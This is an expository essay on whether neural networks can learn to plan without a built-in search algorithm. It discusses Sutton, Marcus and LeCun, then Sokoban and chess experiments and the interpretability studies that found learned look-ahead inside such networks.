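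The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a related objection before Sutton wrote his essay. DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate and mastered Go "without human knowledge". Marcus's *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed what people had built in: the rules, the layout of the board, convolution, a procedure that used the board's symmetry, and the tree search.

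Marcus contrasted AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He assumed that the Atari program couldn't have mastered Go. If that is right, AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because of its additional structure. He also predicted that a single system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either program had.

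Marcus's prediction has not held up well. AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's symmetry procedure and still won 61% of its games against it. MuZero played both board games and Atari games without being given the rules, so it needed less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. But it needed more than the Atari program because it kept the tree search, and Marcus's argument still holds on that point.

Marcus suggests that people learn to think "if I go there, and you go there" by combining more basic abilities, such as an understanding of time, causes and other people's intentions. He doesn't think they are born with a tree search. His list of ten things that AI systems might need from the start includes ways of representing objects, places and causes, and an ability to weigh costs against benefits. On this view, training could produce a planner if people first built in the right representations and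 abilities.

Built-in knowledge still works better than general learning methods in some fields. Nielsen notes that nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable once researchers build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

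This would explain the pattern in game programs quite well. A tree search is easy to write down and works for many games. Rules for judging a chess position well are much harder to write down, and learning took over that part first. Outside games, the hardest thing to write down may be a model of how the world works.

### LeCun's learned model and built-in planner

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, wants AI systems to learn their world model but use a planner designed by people. When Marcus presented his list of ten items in a 2017 debate, LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. But his 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, builds in separate modules for perceiving the situation, predicting what will happen, proposing actions and scoring predicted outcomes.

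The system can act in two ways. In the first, a network links the situation directly to an action, much as a habit does. In the second, the system plans:

1. It proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. A cost module scores those states, with lower costs for better ones.
4. An optimisation procedure changes the proposed actions to reduce the cost, and the prediction starts again.
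5. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, looks at the result, and plans again.

The system can later train the habit-like network to imitate plans it has already worked out. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the future rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves on a distant tree.

Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, tested part of this design in 2025 with a system named V-JEPA 2. Researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and making the network predict a summary of what was missing. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's actions change what the camera sees. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and picks the movement whose predicted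 result is closest to the goal.

The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. For these tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so they supplied part of the plan. It did better than a robot controller that had learned by imitation, but the two systems differed in much more than planning.

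LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue this approach. He maintains that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, partly because they lack this kind of world model and planner. MuZero had already shown that a learned model can work with a hand-designed planner in games, and V-JEPA 2 shows the same outside them. It can't show that the planner has to be hand-designed, and a network that learned to plan with no planner built in would disprove that claim.

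### Do language models confirm the lesson?

People who favour building larger language models often cite Sutton's essay, but Sutton himself doubts this approach. He told Patel in September 2025 that these models clearly use massive amounts of computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the text on the internet and lose out to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another example of his lesson.

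Patel asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for such a system. Sutton replied that in every earlier case people could also have started with human knowledge and added a scalable method later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become locked into the human-knowledge approach. He also argued that a language model has no goal in the outside world and predicts what a person would say, not what will happen.

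In the follow-up *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel first tries to make the strongest case for Sutton's view. Most of the computing power that companies use for a language model goes into running it, and it learns nothing while it runs. Its training uses the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Even when developers train it further with reinforcement learning, people have to design the tasks.

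Patel nevertheless thinks imitation and RL work well together. He borrows a comparison of training text to fossil fuels from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but people couldn't have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them. AlphaGo learned from human games and still became better than any human player, although AlphaZero later did better without them. Patel also argues that developers could not have used RL from scratch to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the models first needed human text to get some answers right.

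The comparison with Go supports Sutton's argument less than it seems. Two programs that play Go at random will finish the game, and one will win, so they immediately have a result to learn from. A program that writes at random will almost never prove a theorem, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Karpathy's early web agent failed for this reason. Learning mathematics or office work without human text may therefore be much harder than learning Go without human games, at least until someone finds a better way to learn from failure.

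*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism, saying that he rules out abilities because of how language models work and ignores evidence that the models have them. This is a fair challenge to his claim that language models have no goals, but it has less force against his prediction that a different kind of system will overtake them, which nobody can check yet.

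Patel concedes that Sutton has identified real gaps. Language models don't keep learning from experience as animals do, they need far too many examples, and they depend on a limited supply of human data. Even if language models reach human-level intelligence first, he expects their successors to follow Sutton's vision.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build such a system. They start from the view that the world is far more complicated than any mind or simulation, so an agent must keep learning throughout its life. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called relying on artificially generated training data "a big mistake", because the program that generates it can capture only a tiny and inaccurate part of the real world. Javed objected to such data because people have to decide which data is good. He agreed that agents should learn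 from simulations, as long as they build the simulators themselves from their own experience and correct them when they are wrong.

The first obstacle is that a network often loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Oak Lab wants each weight to have its own step size, which the system learns to adjust. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change.

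Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard neural networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks when they trained on a long series of them. A method called continual backpropagation largely prevented this by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new ones that had random weights. The tasks included classifying images and making a simulated ant walk, but not planning.

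Oak Lab's second aim is for agents to learn a world model and plan with it. MuZero did this when it learned the rules of its games and planned with what it had learned, although Sutton said in the interview, with some hesitation, that there were no instances of this in AI. Javed makes the more careful claim that nobody has done it with abstractions the system discovered for itself. MuZero looks ahead one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip thinks about flights and hotels without considering each step to the airport.

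Javed and Sutton presented these ideas as a plan for the coming years and gave no results for the complete system. They want the agent to learn its own model and abstractions, but they still seem to expect people to design the planning that uses them. Sutton is closer to LeCun here than his essay might suggest. Language models have developed in a different direction. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried adding tree search to the training of one of its models, with little success.

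## Training experiments with and without a built-in planner

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero relied on search algorithms that people had written. Guez and colleagues built a Sokoban agent without one and compared it with agents whose networks had the outline of a planning procedure built in.

### The DRC agent

The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer has a memory that holds a set of numbers for each square of the board. At each update, a small filter combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours and with the current picture of the board. The version that worked best across tasks has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation. Each layer also gets a summary of the whole board, because information about a distant wall would otherwise take many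 updates to arrive.

Nothing in this design generates moves, predicts their results or compares them. The agent learned from the game's reward alone, on levels of ten by ten squares with four boxes. Guez and colleagues trained the other networks on the same game and tested them all on new levels:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million moves | Solved after 1 billion moves |
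|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | spreads values across a map | 12% | 56% |

A billion moves would take a person about 32 years at one move a second.

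The networks with built-in planning structure did worse than two standard convolutional networks without it. They may have been poorly suited to Sokoban. I2A's previously reported score was 90%, under somewhat different training conditions, and value iteration networks are meant for finding routes. On a route-finding task, the value iteration network solved 80% of layouts after a million moves, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million moves, the DRC led by 99% to 97%. This fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and matters less later, although a two-point lead is small.

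The network without a grid also had three layers and three repeats but solved only 74% of levels, which shows how much the layout of the memory matters. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents also outperform MuZero on Sokoban, so on this game a suitable layout and model-free training can do better than a learned model with a hand-written search.

The agent did well on unfamiliar puzzles. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when puzzles had seven boxes instead of four, compared with 34% for I2A. When Guez and colleagues trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and no repeats, the gap was 33.5 points. If the larger network had used its extra capacity to store answers, its gap should have been wider.

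Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those same levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set contains enough easier levels to prepare an agent for the hard ones. This supports the idea that a planner can form step by step if partial skill earns partial reward.

A hand-written search still helped on the hardest levels. A DRC with nine layers and no repeats solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by the small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

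### Pacing to gain time

Guez and colleagues had found that their agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when forced to stand still for a few steps first. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights to find out why. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with extra time, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early, which can block the other boxes.

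They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. This looks like a mistake, since every move costs a tenth of a point in their version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to calculate, and tested this in several ways:

- Most of the circles began within the first five moves. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared.
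- When the agent was about to walk in a circle, they made it wait for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels it then took the same route as before for at least 30 steps.
- They trained new agents that could choose to wait, at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper waiting was, the more these agents waited, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

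These tests make it very likely that most of the pacing serves to gain time. Training didn't reward pacing directly, but the habit presumably persisted because it loses only a few tenths of a point, less than a stuck box does. Pacing also comes close to thinking in Hanna and Corrado's sense. They left open whether an agent would keep thinking if it faced more situations than it could store actions for, as a small network facing 900,000 levels probably does.

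Extra thinking time does not always help. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers, which accept only 10 by 10 boards, and the altered network solved some levels with three to four times the area. But it failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it had to think. The levels that benefited from extra time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. If the agent does search, it probably searches differently from A*.

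### Exchanging search for training

An engineer can strengthen a game program by training its network for longer or by letting it search more before each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the tradeoff between the two in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the number of positions they could search per move from 1 to 512.

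On the largest board, a system trained with ten times as much compute played just as well with about one-fifteenth as much search compute. This trade-off continues until the search covers only one position, when no programmed look-ahead remains.

Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training to gain the same strength. His explanation for the amount search needs is that it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet. The extra training still takes a lot of computing in absolute terms, so it saves computing overall only if the network then plays enough games.

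He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had discovered some key idea, but found none. Strength rose smoothly with compute, and each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's training curves but does not test his exchange rate.

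### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to replace search in chess altogether. For each legal move in each position from ten million human games, they had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without exploring any replies.

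In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with tree search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran their own tournament, which shows what search adds to programs that have it:

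| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | – | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Both programs have two networks, and the table gives the rating of the stronger one playing without search. Search added 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A player rated 440 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The transformer was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close that gap.

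The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The Stockfish estimates it was trained on counted every forced win as 100%, so a win in three moves scored the same as a win in five, and the transformer could switch from one winning line to another without completing either. A planner trained on the same estimates would also have had no reason to prefer the quicker win, so this trouble isn't proof that the transformer can't plan.

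Later networks do better. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, plays better than theirs at a similar size and with less computing. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates another Leela network, BT4, at grandmaster level without search. It also reports that BT4 beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to none, though five games against one player is weak evidence.

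These networks play without search, but search produced their training data. Ruoss and colleagues used estimates that Stockfish computed by searching, and Leela's networks and the Hex networks learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves. The experiments show that training can compress much of what a search finds into a network, but they can't show that a network would have become as strong if nobody had written a search.

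### Where search helps MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much the search contributes at each stage. MuZero uses its search in three ways. During training, the search chooses the moves that produce new experience, and its conclusions become targets for the network to imitate. After training, it chooses the moves again. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Pac-Man-style games and simulated robots. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%, the median scores were:

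- looking only one step ahead in training, with no search in play: 46.7%
- full search to choose moves in training: 66.7%
- full search to set targets in training: 68.5%
- full search for both in training: 90.3%
- full search in training and in play: 100%

Most of the benefit therefore came during training. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. Deep search was often unnecessary, since agents that looked just two steps ahead in training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go.

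Letting trained agents search much more than they had in training lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points, probably because small errors in the learned model built up. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator raised the score by only about two points. In new mazes, search with the simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that popular test tasks may not require much planning, including some that appear to, such as Sokoban. The learning rule of Oh, Farquhar and colleagues supports this conclusion, since it beat MuZero on Atari without a tree search. Go is an exception, because search after training greatly improves play.

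### Model-based choices from model-free training

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes the two-step task, a test psychologists use to tell model-based from model-free choices. A person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but sometimes the screens are swapped. On that screen the person makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of a reward change slowly over time.

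Unusual trials help distinguish habit from the use of a model of the task. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on the yellow screen, which rarely follows left, and wins. A simple habit makes left more attractive because a reward followed it. Someone who uses a model of the task will choose right next time, because right leads to yellow more reliably.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on many rounds of a version of this task. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. The researchers analysed its choices with the method neuroscientists use for people and found the model-based pattern. Without information about rewards, the network did no better than chance. Its weights don't change during a round, so it must adapt through its internal activity, using a procedure it learned in training.

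The procedure need not involve looking ahead. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a habit based on recent rewards can produce the same pattern. With enough practice at the task, an agent can learn a rule such as "If yellow has just been rewarded, choose right" without predicting anything. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later extension in which a network also learns from experience simulated with a learned model, which is closer to planning.

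*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used a much richer setting. Its agents search for food in a large area where they can see only part of their surroundings, food patches run out, and there are predators. The agents are small recurrent networks with no explicit world model, trained with a standard model-free method. Chua, a co-author, says the agents plan and recall over hundreds of steps. Good memory could account for some of this, because an agent that remembers where it found food can return there without comparing alternatives.

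### Search without gradients

These networks all learned by gradient descent, but in 2007 Edward Robinson, Timothy Ellis and Alastair Channon used evolution instead. Their agents had to reach a reward on the far side of a river in a grid world. To cross, an agent had to carry stones to the water and build a bridge, but it earned no reward for doing either.

The evolved agents built bridges, but only one of their two networks was evolved. Evolution set the weights of that network, which determined which kinds of object should attract or repel the agent at that moment. The second network, designed by hand, turned these preferences into a path around obstacles. An agent can therefore build a bridge by following a few rules, such as heading for water whenever it is carrying a stone. Robinson and colleagues stressed that their agents did not search through future states. The experiment shows that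 evolution can find behaviour that looks deliberate but involves no look-ahead.

Evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network's weights, have since become practical for much larger networks. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI took ten minutes to train a simulated human figure to walk, using 1,440 processor cores. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models with billions of weights, testing only about 30 altered copies per round. It did better than two standard RL methods on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Solving Countdown usually takes trial and error, but these models had already learned from human text. Guez and colleagues may have produced a planner from random weights with gradient descent, but neither of these results shows evolution doing so.

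### Putting the search back in

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) took the opposite approach and built in as good a search as possible. The system gets the rules of each problem in logical form and runs a best-first search. It keeps a list of possible next moves and always picks the most promising, based on the cost so far and a neural network's estimate of the cost still to come. The network learns from each solution or dead end the search finds, which makes the next search more efficient.

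On 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes, the trained network solved 681 when it just took the move it rated highest. With the search, it solved all 1,000 and examined an average of 207 positions per level. LAMA, a planning program with no learned parts, examined about 3,150 per level. The DRC solved 99% of levels of the same size without programmed search, but the two networks were trained too differently for a fair comparison.

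Search did not always help. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the network trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks and solved every test problem without search, including some with 488 blocks. With search it solved only 79%, because there were so many possible moves that the search reached its limit. Best-first search also has to compare distant positions, and the network was worse at this than at ranking the moves in one position.

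LAMA did better on several other problems. It solved every test in a satellite-scheduling task, where the network solved 61% without search and 33% with it. On much larger Sokoban levels, LAMA solved 44% and the network with search solved 32%. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 tiles, the new system never found a solution in training, so it had nothing to learn from and failed every test.

The best choice depended on the problem, so these results don't support either side of the argument about built-in knowledge. A programmed search was most useful when it could find the early successes needed for learning.

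### What good play leaves open

The DRC agent passes the usual behavioural tests for planning, but so could a network that improves a rough answer by repeatedly applying many heuristics. For example, it might start with a likely route for each box and correct it a little at each update with rules such as "not into that corner", without ever comparing two complete routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively think that their agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the best one.

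Success at Sokoban is also weaker evidence of look-ahead than it appears, since MuZero plays nearly as well with its search switched off. But MuZero's network might have learned to look ahead internally, and so might the chess transformers. Their scores on unfamiliar positions rule out memorization, but they could come from either a search spread across the network's layers or a very large number of good rules about chess.

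Researchers can test these possibilities by examining the network itself. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban and found that it stores the boxes' future moves.

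## Signs of planning inside game-playing networks

A network can contain information about its future moves without planning them. Suppose a Sokoban network always makes the nearest push that brings a box closer to a target. Activity that encodes only which side of the box the target is on would predict many of its later pushes, so a probe trained on that activity would seem to have found a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore did more than probe a DRC agent, the Sokoban network without a built-in planner. They also tested whether it formed and revised plans before acting, and whether it followed a plan that they had altered.

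### Reading the plan

They guessed that a planner would keep track of two facts about every square on the board:

- the side from which the player will next step onto it, if ever
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever.

Each fact has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. In a one-box puzzle where the player pushes the box down once and then right onto the target, the push label is "down" for the box's starting square, "right" for the square below it, and "never" for all the others.

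The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can fill them in until it has finished the level. Bush and colleagues recorded the agent playing 3,000 levels and trained probes to predict the labels from its internal activity at each step. Each layer of the agent's memory holds 32 numbers per square. The simplest probe reads only the numbers for the square in question, *g*, and gives each label *k* a score

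*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

where *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned for that label. The label with the highest score is its answer. With 160 weights in all, such a probe has little room to solve Sokoban by itself.

Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted this would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a measure that counts all five labels equally and runs from 0 to 1. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the probes scored above 0.8 for the player's steps and above 0.86 for pushes in every layer, while probes trained on only the picture of the board scored about 0.2 and 0.25. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved their scores, which suggests that the agent stores each label at the square it describes.

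### Watching it form

Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board after each of the agent's three updates per move. The arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at the same time.

This resembles bidirectional search, a known method that can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. With three options at each of ten steps, a search from one end checks up to 59,049 sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle check 486 in total.

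The agent also dropped bad routes. In the level mentioned earlier, where a box blocks the corridor to its target, the arrows first followed the corridor and then changed to a longer route that the player could complete. In another level, the agent first routed two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. It formed sensible routes even with six boxes, though its training levels had only four, and on boards from which the researchers had removed the player.

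Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the routes easy to see, and a picture of a route changing doesn't show why it changed. They also ran a more systematic test on 1,000 levels, making the agent stand still for the first five steps of each. This gave it 15 extra updates. With more updates, the plan that the probes read from its memory matched its later moves more closely, which wouldn't happen if the agent were just retrieving fixed answers.

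To see when the plans appeared in training, the researchers tested a copy of the agent saved every million moves over the first 50 million. The copies with clearer plans also solved more levels when given extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to plan, though two abilities can improve together without one causing the other.

### Changing it

To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues used the probe's weights in reverse. They added *w*ₖ to the 32 numbers for a square:

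*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

This raises the score of label *k* at that square. In half of the test levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other half, one box could reach its target by a short or a long path. Each half had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs.

The agent normally takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the label "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction that leads along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of about the same size.

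| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it, but their success varied greatly from one set to another. The probe's weights worked much better in nearly every case, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan changed to fit the new route. This is hard to explain unless the agent uses the stored routes to choose its moves.

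### How the network builds a route

Interventions show that the agent uses a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar DRC agent to find out. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board.

The plan can be read without a probe. In 59 of the network's channels, called path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the more distant future. The agent needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, because it has to store the later push without disturbing the earlier one.

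Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is at most only partly due to the number of channels erased.

The same study shows how a probe can mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to make a different move of their choosing in 53.2% of cases by changing the channels for the player's movement, but in only 20.7% by using probes for that movement. Besides those channels, the probes had given weight to others that tend to vary with the plan but do not control the agent's moves.

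The network builds its routes with kernels, the small filters that connect neighbouring squares. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board place the first values beside boxes and targets.
2. At each update, "plan extension kernels" lengthen a route by a square or so. A box pushed right ends up one square to the right, so a high value in a "right" channel spreads to the next square along. Other kernels do the reverse, working back from the targets.
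3. Another set of kernels lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
4. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route. These values then spread back along it and weaken it, so that an alternative can take over.
5. If a box could leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active.

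Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but within a couple of moves only one remained active. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In another level, a route extending backward from the target hit a wall, and the agent abandoned it and found another. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the planned route went through the wall.

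The mechanism also helps to explain why the agent failed on large zigzag levels. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the agent solve such levels up to 25 by 25 squares, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve one of 40 by 40. The original agent apparently had the right procedure, but its internal representation of a long route faded before the route was complete.

### Is this planning or a set of rules?

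The extension kernels perform look-ahead. They represent what a push does, and the network applies them repeatedly to work out where a box can go on a particular board. This explains why the agent can handle layouts it has never met. Each kernel is a simple rule about neighbouring squares, but that does not make it just a heuristic, since programmers also build search algorithms out of simple rules. A heuristic such as "never push a box into a corner" identifies good moves without representing their effects.

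The agent compares routes more crudely. Its training reward penalises every move, but the values in the path channels don't measure a route's length. The agent prefers the route that connects a box to a target first, usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They still conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches internally.

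That conclusion seems reasonable if a simple competition between routes counts as search. The agent works out alternative routes, discards those that fail and acts on the one that is left. So it chooses between alternatives, at least for the routes of a single box, contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier guess. This is still much simpler than comparing complete solutions to a level.

Their explanation is still partial. They couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and their labels for the others fit loosely. A simple formula based on the board and the agent's later moves had a correlation of about 0.66 with the box channels and 0.51 with the player channels. Their main examples also follow one box at a time, while much of the difficulty of Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way. They did find path channels and extension kernels in four more networks of the same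 design, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

### Looking for future moves in chess

Chess is a harder test, because the opponent's replies matter and the network is much larger. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a transformer from Leela Chess Zero with 109 million weights. They switched off Leela's tree search, so the network had to choose a move after processing the position once. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so researchers can see which squares affect its choice.

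Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the third move in a sequence is the first player's second turn. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. The selection excluded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. It also excluded puzzles that the main Leela network failed, because it would have been unclear which future moves to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared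 with 47% before the selection. The results were stronger on these puzzles than on the rest.

The evidence came from three experiments. In the first, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, that affected the main network's choice of move much more than the weaker network's. They ran the main network on both positions and copied its activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move less likely, that square must have held information the network needed.

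In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison excluded the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons. For the most important of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, the average reduction was only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

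The second experiment examined how the information travels. Each attention head has 4,096 numbers, one for each ordered pair of squares, that control how much information passes from one square to the other. In one head, a single number often controlled the flow from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to below 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting this one to zero had a much larger effect than setting all the others in the same head to zero together.

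Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

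The third experiment used a probe to predict the landing square of the third move from the network's activity and the square of the first move. The probe was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when it read the activity of an untrained network. This result would prove little by itself, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

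### Seven moves and two alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) took up that question and also tested for moves further ahead. Probes could still find the fifth move in a line and, much less reliably, the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than with an untrained network, so that move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

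The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from later moves. It does this mainly when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, whether early or late in the line. Because it works at several points in a line, it is more like a general method than a memorised sequence. But it depends on the pattern of captures, as one would expect if the network had learned to recognise certain tactics.

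To see whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the later moves of both lines affect its choice of first move. But a tree search examines far more than two lines, and Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

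### The dispute over Leela

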